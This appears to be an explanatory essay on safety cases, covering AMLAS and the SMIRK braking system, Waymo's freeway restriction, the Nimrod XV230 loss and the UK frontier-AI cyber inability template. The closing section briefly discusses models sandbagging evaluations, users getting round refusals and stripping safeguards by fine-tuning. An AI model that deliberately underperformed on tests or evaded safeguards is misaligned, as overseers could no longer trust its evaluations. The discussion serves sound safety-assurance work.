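Those 34 items come from AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument template in GSN, which developers fill in with their own evidence. If a stage gives a bad result, they may have to return to an earlier one.

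In the scoping stage, the developers work out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the machine-learning component. They start from a hazard analysis of the system, which AMLAS takes as given. SMIRK's argument therefore has an explicit assumption near the top that this analysis is correct.

The requirements stage turns the results into testable requirements for the model. Some concern performance, such as a maximum error rate, and others concern robustness to variation in the inputs. Experts or simulations are then used to check whether a model that met these requirements would make the system safe. For SMIRK, reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements document and added two requirements, that the component must identify pedestrians of any size and that it must identify pedestrians of any appearance.

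AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers need one set for training, one for their own tests and one for verification. Whoever collects the verification data should look for realistic examples that could make the model fail and withhold them from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those particular examples.

The next stage is training, which AMLAS calls model learning. The developers choose a type of model, train several candidates and log their decisions and reasons. They test the candidates on the internal test data, and if none is good enough, they return to the data or the requirements.

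At the verification stage, people who did not build the model test it on the hidden data. For SMIRK, these testers were engineers from the Swedish company Infotiv. Another company, Semcon, had led the model's development.

In the deployment stage, the developers put the model into the complete system and test whether it still meets its requirements. They also have to predict what errors the model will make and show that the rest of the system can handle them.

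### A missed pedestrian, from hazard to test result

The team held a hazard workshop and found two ways SMIRK could hurt someone. It could miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. Either could be fatal. A single system requirement addresses both: SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

To guard against missed pedestrians, the team required the recognition component to identify the pedestrian in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away. No finite set of tests can confirm this for every scenario, so they added numerical limits. For example, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, counted image by image.

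The team's traceability table links that limit to one data requirement, that the images must represent every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The simulator has a catalogue of eight human figures: six adults in casual or office clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The team ran each figure through the same 616 scripted scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. They trained the detector on three of the adults and kept the boy, the road worker and a woman in a business suit for verification. The test would therefore only show whether the detector recognised new people in familiar situations. Under AMLAS, verification data should also concentrate on difficult conditions.

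In the verification data, 92,592 images show a pedestrian within 50 m. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of them, or 0.18%. The complete system, which also checks for unfamiliar inputs, missed the pedestrian in 2,927, or 3.2%. Both rates are below the 7% limit, so this chain from hazard to test result holds.

The main results on the verification data were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with input check |
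|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

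Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the detector alone fails the limit on false positives, and they cite this as a reason for the input check. They conclude that the component with the check meets every requirement, but for the last row that depends on which limit the reader uses. The written requirement allows the component to miss the pedestrian in more than one image out of five in at most 1% of sequences. The results table allows 3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At 2.3%, the component passes the test in the table but fails the written requirement. A short script that compared the two documents could have caught this.

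The sequence result is also worrying because the misses cluster. If the misses within 80 m were spread at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual rate is about six times higher, so after missing a pedestrian in one image, the component is much more likely than usual to miss them in the next few. An error rate per image can't reveal this, which is a good reason to have a requirement on sequences.

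Another weakness is where the limits come from. The 93% is taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance that only illustrates what a performance requirement might look like. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests, but this shows only that SMIRK can reach 93%, not that 93% is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect the acceptable level of risk to come from the wider safety process, for example from the performance of an existing system or the judgement of domain experts.

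*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for the most critical safety functions in industry. It puts typical error rates for machine-learning classifiers between one in ten and one in a thousand, and SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2% falls in that range. The comparison is rough, because SMIRK gets several images of each pedestrian and the driver can also brake. A complete case would have to use those facts to calculate how often the car would hit someone, and the SMIRK case doesn't.

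### The check that rejected the road worker

The input check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The team trained it on the same images as the detector, so it reconstructs familiar objects more accurately than unfamiliar ones. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction therefore suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. In that case, SMIRK does not brake for it.

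To test this, the team sent cubes, cones, spheres and pyramids across the road. The detector sometimes classified these shapes as pedestrians, and the check rejected all of these false detections. When the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, it detected large changes such as nightfall or fog but missed the shapes, which took up too little of the picture. The check worked better when the autoencoder received only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard size. It was still unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for anything nearer than 10 m.

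On the verification data, the check cut false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The trade is worse than it looks, because about half of the original 330 false positives were children whom the detector had found but boxed inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right. The check therefore removed roughly 165 detections of pyramids mistaken for pedestrians and added 2,762 misses.

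Borg and colleagues argue for accepting more misses. They rate the driver's control as high when the system misses a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing when the car suddenly brakes by itself. This is reasonable up to a point, but emergency braking is most useful when the driver is not paying attention, and an inattentive driver is a poor backup.

The road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of them within 50 m. The paper gives no miss rate for him at that distance, but its tables allow an estimate. Each figure appears in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 m show the road worker. SMIRK would miss him in nearly 9% of them, above the 7% limit.

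This probably happened because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. The check worked as designed, since it is meant to reject things that don't resemble the training data. But rejecting him conflicts with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the paper doesn't discuss this conflict. It treats children as the most difficult group and shows that they pass, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 m. That makes sense for the detector alone, which missed many distant children, but with the check switched on, the road worker is at greater risk.

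Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. The team chose this rule because only one object ever appears at a time. If the check wrongly rejects a person before braking starts, the car won't brake for that person at all.

### Braking in the simulator

The deployment tests ran the whole system on a simulated road. For the pedestrian scenarios, the team divided each variable, such as the pedestrian's speed or starting point, into a few ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They picked 25 that together included every pair of ranges from any two variables. They used the same method to choose 13 scenarios with shapes instead of pedestrians, and repeated all 38 with small random changes.

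SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the road worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit the pedestrian. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before it hit her. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked but "barely reduces the speed", and they don't explain why full braking achieved so little. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

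SMIRK never braked for a shape, but the shapes appeared in only 13 scenarios and 13 variations on them. By the rule of three, even 26 independent random trials without a failure would be consistent with ghost braking in up to about 11% of cases. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to look for combinations that cause failures, but it can't show that the failure rate is low.

### Leaving the simulator

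Borg and colleagues claim only that the recognition component meets its requirements in the simulator. Apart from the sequence limit and the road worker, the case gives good evidence for that claim. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, warns users never to put SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Most of the argument's structure could carry over to a real car, but much of the evidence could not. For example, one claim in the verification argument is that the test platform is representative of the platform the system will run on. This is easy to support for SMIRK because both are the same simulator, but on a real road it would be one of the hardest claims in the case to support. In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators.

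The data requirement on pedestrian types has a similar problem. The team met it by including all eight figures in the simulator's catalogue, which has no girls, no female road workers and nobody in a wheelchair. They usefully compared the mix of ages and sexes with Swedish accident statistics, but eight figures can't represent the people on Swedish roads. Other objects are even less varied. They appear in the simulated scenes only if a script puts them there, so the scenes contain no postboxes or deer. Every pedestrian also gives the same radar signal.

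The case also depends on the rest of the car. RISE assumes that the development process fulfils ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, and that somebody else has checked the software tools. These assumptions are acceptable for a research project, but a manufacturer would have to replace each one with evidence.

Even for a demonstration, the industrial partners were so reluctant to accept any suggestion of liability that the team largely removed the record of which partner had done what. This makes it harder for a reviewer to judge the competence and independence of the people who produced the evidence, and Borg and colleagues accept that it weakens their work.

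AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* later added 104 sequences with several pedestrians, which SMIRK's original operating conditions excluded. These sequences would be a useful test of the rule about rejected objects, because a system that sees several people can't treat everything in view as one object. Hawkins, AMLAS's first author, has since proposed that developers look for reasons why each new layer of an argument might be wrong before they build the next. At SMIRK's data stage, such a review might have led someone to ask what the input check would do with a person in unfamiliar clothes.

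### Waymo on real roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a safety case for the whole driving system. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes the approach. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the argument covers hazards from the design of the vehicle and its software, from the way it drives, and from running the taxi service. Waymo updates the case as it learns from operation, and separately assesses the credibility of the argument and evidence. The paper doesn't include the evidence, so outsiders can't trace a hazard to a test result as they can with SMIRK.

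Waymo has a kind of evidence that SMIRK lacks. In the company's published analyses, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence about average safety because it comes from real roads, measures actual harm and has an explicit baseline. Since the data come from real roads, Waymo doesn't have to argue that a simulated pedestrian can stand in for a real one.

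On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company from the state's freeways. The department acted after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). It called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes it as an attempt to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. After the restriction, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets.

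The crash record and the ban are consistent. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries and, if so, they don't add to the count of injury crashes. They are still hazards, because a car that enters a closure could hit the people working there. Crash statistics reveal a hazard only after it has hurt enough people to affect the numbers, and a regulator has good reason to act sooner.

An average over all miles can also hide a problem in a rare situation, just as the pharmacy's overall figure could hide its dosage errors. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Freeway construction closures probably made up a tiny share of the miles Waymo's cars drove, so the cars could handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record.

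The recurrence damages the safety case more than any single incident would. Similar events had happened in May, and Technopolis News reports that the department had already imposed a restriction and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Cars then entered a closure again, which is a rebutting defeater for any claim that those steps had solved the problem.

The new restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so the burden of proof is on the company. Waymo needs evidence about how the corrected software behaves around cones, closed lanes and police cars on a freeway, and more miles on city streets wouldn't help much. The evidence needs to include layouts that its engineers did not use to develop the fix.

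## A safety case that failed: the Nimrod aircraft

California's regulator acted on Waymo's freeway incidents even though, according to the company, nobody had been hurt. Engineers had listed a fire hazard on the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, but nobody fixed it, and about two years later it caused a fire that killed a crew.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. All 14 people aboard died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. A fuel leak onto a hot pipe, rather than enemy action, caused the fire. The pipe was in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

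The Nimrod's safety case was finished the year before the aircraft was lost. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the loss. In his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### Hazard H73

The aircraft's makers had introduced the danger in stages. In about 1969 they fitted a duct to carry hot air from one engine to another, so the crew could restart engines in flight. It ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. They connected another hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, which made spills more likely. In November 2004 a hot duct ruptured in a different Nimrod.

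New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

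Haddon-Cave reports in the review's executive summary that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlap, and Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot ducts, was in both. BAE Systems had therefore recorded the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 without properly assessing it, which in the pharmacy example would be a risk card with no test report behind it.

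At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the assessment, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. This made the unfinished assessment much more dangerous. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and its team didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

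The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so a catastrophic fire can be rated tolerable if somebody judges it rare enough. Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

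Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems' reply that the cause "will never finally be determined". This is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave concluded only that an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel. But he had no doubt that the hot ducts ignited it, and the safety case should have dealt with them wherever the fuel came from.

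Hindsight is a better objection, but it doesn't excuse the sign-off. The crucial entry is easy to pick out after the explosion, but a reader in 2004 could have seen that 40% of the hazards were open, even without knowing which one would matter.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is evidence of safety, but much of it came from what was in effect a different aircraft, because Nimrods didn't have the permanent refuelling equipment for roughly the first 20 years. By the time of the safety case, the fleet was also older and flying more demanding operations.

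The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which hadn't alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each leak that didn't start a fire made the next seem more acceptable, although fuel could still reach the hot duct.

A team that starts by assuming a system is safe can easily treat the safety case as a matter of collecting support. Haddon-Cave found this across military safety cases, whose writers argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking how each hazard might make it unsafe. The York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly had recommended that safety cases be used to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to identify where they aren't yet. Haddon-Cave similarly wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The name alone wouldn't change much, but a team that has to list its uncontrolled risks has an obvious place to record H73.

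Another general fault is to treat the document as the product, which Kelly called the biggest trap in safety-case work. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who produced huge reports on equipment they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices, and who gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had also seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned that such complexity gives false comfort. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod fleet's base, were the people most likely to know how the aircraft leaked in practice, but they had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

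Reviewers have to challenge what they read. Kelly pointed out that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that projects often lack people with the skills to criticise. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether the writers had followed the process rather than whether the argument was good.

The ministry should have known about these problems, because witnesses had described similar ones to the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. They said that outside consultants wrote ineffective safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Lord Cullen led that inquiry, and his earlier Piper Alpha inquiry had recommended safety cases for oil platforms. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes his view that a safety case should be "an aid to thinking about risk".

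Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases, written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement that December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. In-house authors know the equipment better, but they may also share their colleagues' belief that it is safe. The ministry's own team was no more sceptical about the Nimrod than its contractors were, so cases written in-house still need an independent critic.

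### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that they invite this kind of failure. Her papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). As Hawkins notes, her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. One is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold and to overlook evidence against it. People writing a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe, so they spend their time looking for support. A regulator who follows their argument may adopt the same outlook instead of trying to prove them wrong.

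In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe, and gives the Nimrod as the example.

Almost any reviewer is prone to confirmation bias, so it counts against safety cases only if they make it worse. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, states the claim that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety-case regime than under one where they apply prescribed measures and tick them off.

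Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubted this. In another thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. He also knew companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and he saw no systematic bias in the assessors. His experience is useful, but he was judging colleagues he respected, and confirmation bias is hard to see from outside.

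Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, reply to critics in *Safety Cases* (2020). They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Rushby, who is also sympathetic to assurance cases, treats countering this bias as one of the two main problems in evaluating them. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

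The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether prescriptive rules work better, which can't be settled from the Nimrod example. The aircraft's safety case closely fits Leveson's description, but the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe and might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. The usual remedy is to assign someone to attack the case by raising defeaters, writing a counter-case that the system is unsafe, or filing a report of dissent.

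### Thirty-three fallacies

Critics also need to be able to recognize bad reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues list 33 fallacies in eight categories for engineers with no training in logic. They started from five general catalogues, removed fallacies they thought unlikely in a safety argument, such as threats and appeals to outrage, and merged near-duplicates. The examples here apply the categories to the warehouse robot.

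| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes its claim or makes it true by definition | "The robot detects every person", where a person is anyone it detects |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides weak support | Forty pages on the battery and one line on braking |
| Fallacious appeals | The authority or comparison doesn't bear on the claim | "Most warehouses use this sensor" |
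| Mathematical fallacies | The statistics don't support the conclusion | "Ten clean runs show a failure rate below 0.01%" |
| Unsupported assertions | The author gives no evidence | "We have identified every credible hazard" |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some cases, and the author generalises | "It stopped for the site manager, so it stops for everyone" |
| Omission of key evidence | Something necessary is missing | Separate tests of the camera and the brakes, but none of both together |
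| Linguistic fallacies | The wording is vague or misleading | "The robot responds appropriately to people" |

The fallacies are grouped by the kind of argument they appear in, so a reviewer reading statistics can go straight to the five mathematical ones. Greenwell and colleagues left out wishful thinking, because nobody is likely to write it into an argument explicitly, and they assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. The Nimrod case involved something close to both. A reviewer with the list might still have recognised "safe anyway" as arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. That reasoning is acceptable only if somebody has searched thoroughly for evidence against the claim.

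Unsupported claims in an AI case can be easy to miss when they sound like common sense. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, and it lists as evidence a forecast of how far these would raise the model's capabilities. If a developer simply wrote that no such improvement would make the model dangerous, that claim would be unsupported.

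Irrelevant evidence can be harder to spot because the test itself may be excellent. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and cite a test in which it refused 99% of dangerous requests. That result would be relevant to a claim about safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Someone who found a way round the refusals could still get useful answers.

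Greenwell and colleagues based the list partly on three real safety cases, which two of them read independently. One was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in its nine pages of GSN diagrams, and 16 of these used the wrong reasons. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training.

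One reviewer found 15 of the 29 faults and the other found 18, so they had only four in common. Even that overstates their agreement, because 15 of the 29 were repeats of a single bad inference, which one reviewer stopped marking after the first few. If the repeats are counted as one fault, the diagrams contained 15 different faults, and the reviewers had only one in common.

In a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace, the reviewers found 14 fallacies in two pages of diagrams. Its writers had argued that the airspace would be safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The third case, for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, was much better. One reviewer found nothing wrong with it, and the other found two omissions, including a lack of evidence for the claim that uncertainties had been treated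 pessimistically.

These counts measure faults in reasoning and don't show whether a system is dangerous. The waste store might be unsafe despite its good argument, and the airspace plan might be safe. Two of the cases were at an early stage. Both reviewers were from outside the industries, so experts might have found different faults or filled some gaps from their own knowledge.

### Do safety cases reduce harm?

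Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, consider the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main study of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners judged their own work, and practitioners can't easily tell whether an accident would have happened without the safety case. Published accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that even practitioners' views have had little systematic study.

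Safety cases cost money that a company could spend on more testing or on following a detailed standard, so they should be judged against those alternatives. Some critics think prescriptive standards written for one industry would be a better use of the money.

Serious accidents are so rare that a controlled test of safety cases would have to be enormous. Suppose that aircraft without a good safety case have one fatal accident per 1,000 aircraft-years, and that a good case halves the rate. Researchers would need about 45,000 aircraft-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 1,000 aircraft in each group for 45 years, with nearly 70 fatal accidents in total. Even this is optimistic, because all aircraft of one type share the same design faults and the same safety case, so the study would also need many types of aircraft.

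Companies are also unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice, and they keep most safety cases confidential. Researchers cannot hold everything else constant either, because the effect of a safety case probably depends on the regulator, the engineers and how unfamiliar the system is.

Habli and colleagues propose smaller studies to test whether safety cases work the way they are supposed to. In their example, researchers would compare a safety case in GSN, a hazard log and the documents required by DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines. They would assess how well engineers understood the system's hazards under each approach, then count software-related safety events over five years. Nobody has run this study, but a plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to conventional wheel brakes but would reduce events in an aircraft that taxis by itself.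 If so, AI systems should benefit more than most.

Researchers have been no more rigorous about improvements to the method. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds that researchers who propose ways to calculate confidence seldom test them by experiment or against past cases, and usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer.

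A much easier experiment would be to plant faults in safety arguments and count how many reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of this kind with students and professional engineers, to see whether the list of fallacies made reviewers more accurate, but their paper describes only the plan. Ten years later, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues noted in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that people still reviewed these arguments by hand and that the expertise was expensive. This makes it more surprising that so little is known about how well people review them.

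Such a trial needs no accidents and could finish in weeks. It would measure how well reviewers perform when they read the case, so it would probably overstate the performance of reviews like the Nimrod's, where the independent adviser signed off reports it hadn't read.

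## The UK template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills

Language models have no equivalent of the drawings that showed the Nimrod's engineers which pipes carried hot air. Developers discover a model's abilities by testing it after training, so for years their usual reason for calling a new model safe was that it had done badly at dangerous tasks.

In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues). It sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, a case that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills. Earlier papers had only sketched parts of such a case. The template is about a hypothetical model, so a developer would have to supply the test results.

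The central claim is that the model couldn't give attackers dangerous help even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument, called an inability argument, because it was the simplest and best understood. They also mention control arguments, in which safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm, and trustworthiness arguments, in which a capable model reliably behaves well. In 2024 developers mostly relied on inability arguments, often without writing them down.

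### From cyber risk to a test score

The goal is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." A full safety case would include similar goals for other dangers, such as biological weapons. The developer would also have to show that the list of dangers is complete and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues deliberately put no number on "unacceptable" because nobody can reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. Reviewers therefore have no fixed standard.

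The argument then splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Because nobody can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, the developer would watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appeared, and take the model offline in an emergency. This evidence is meant to support the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", but at best monitoring shows that the developer would notice an attack and react, perhaps after it had harmed someone. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters themselves: the harm could come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

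For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the power supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The AI model gives the attacker "uplift" if it raises their performance to that of a higher tier of attacker. The next tier is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

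This definition covers gains in skill but not in volume. If a criminal who already has an apprentice's skills uses the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one, the criminal stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future research.

The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption would be fair for a person but is less reliable for language models, which are sometimes good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. An attack that looks advanced to an expert might therefore not be advanced for the model.

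The example requires two abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them. Testers can't try either on a real power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. These are common security puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice system. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or doesn't. The developer sets a pass mark based on how well apprentices do and claims that the model didn't score above it.

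A low score could also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. How hard they must try depends on the attacker in the risk model. For a sophisticated attacker, they should give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through many steps on its own, and train it further on relevant examples. They should stop only when further effort brings little improvement.

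The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models. They suggested extra training as a safeguard here too, because training on correct solutions would make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. Google DeepMind later wrote a separate case about whether its models could deceive their developers in such ways.

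For the worked example to succeed, all five of these claims must hold:

| Claim | Main support | Defeaters in the template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Expert analysis of threats | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| The puzzles and pass mark are good stand-ins for real attacks | Experiments with people, expert judgement | Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly; total scores may miss real abilities |
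| The test set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model | Expert judgement | None |
| The model scored no higher than the apprentices | Test results and a second review of them | None |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Records of the testers' efforts, results of extra training | Others may have better techniques or private data; the model may hide its ability |

### Puzzles and power stations

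Goemans and colleagues think completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases, because a developer can't know whether it has found every risk model or used enough kinds of test. The step from the puzzles to real attacks is probably even weaker, because the developer can't check the puzzle scores against real attacks. A developer can add a missing risk model once somebody points it out, but nobody will let it use a model to help a novice attack a water company to see whether the scores predicted the outcome. A carmaker, by contrast, can eventually find out on real roads whether its simulated pedestrians were realistic.

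An inability argument also needs a stronger proxy than most uses of a test do. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks where performance correlates with the real ability. Correlation is enough to rank models, but an inability argument works only if failing the puzzles implies that the model can't give dangerous help. A model could fail every puzzle on its own and still explain an error message to a novice, who then completes the attack.

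The result also depends on how testers count successes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of puzzle in 5% of attempts. Its average score is poor, probably well below an apprentice's. But an attacker with several weeks could run it 50 times, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The attacker would still have to recognise the success, but that is often easy in hacking.

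Testers can measure help more directly with a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Such studies are expensive, and volunteers don't have a criminal's motivation, so they may give up early and make the model look less useful than it would be to someone determined. If the apprentices who set the pass mark also gave up early, that would lower the mark and make the test more cautious. Goemans and colleagues accept that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from people.

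They also suggest asking forecasters to predict how test results will carry over to new conditions, and having outsiders check the choice of tasks. Outside checks would make it harder for a company to pick puzzles that its model fails, but they wouldn't remove the basic difficulty, since outsiders can't observe real attacks under controlled conditions either.

### When the model can do it

By 2026, leading models could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real software, so their developers can no longer argue that the models lack dangerous cyber skills. Exploiting real software is stronger evidence of those skills than any puzzle score, because it demonstrates them directly.

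The template no longer applies to these models, and developers must argue from safeguards instead, for example that the model refuses dangerous requests and that the company detects people who try to get round the refusals. An inability argument may still work for a small model or a different harm. The template's testing requirements are still useful, because anyone judging safeguards needs to know how much damage the model could do without them.

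The change is most awkward for developers who let people download their models. Users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, so those developers' best argument was that the model lacked dangerous cyber skills.

### How confidence adds up

Each claim in the template is either true or false, but a developer is never certain which. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and using those probabilities to calculate one for the goal.

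Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of the five claims in the table. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is almost a one-in-four chance that at least one is false.

The claims probably aren't independent, since a rushed team might both misread the results and fail to draw out the model's full ability. However the claims are related, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, because each has a 5% chance of being false and the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 5 × 5% = 25%. The chance that all five are true would be exactly 75% if no two claims could be false together, and 95% if the claims could only be false together.

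In general, for *n* claims with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the two calculations are:

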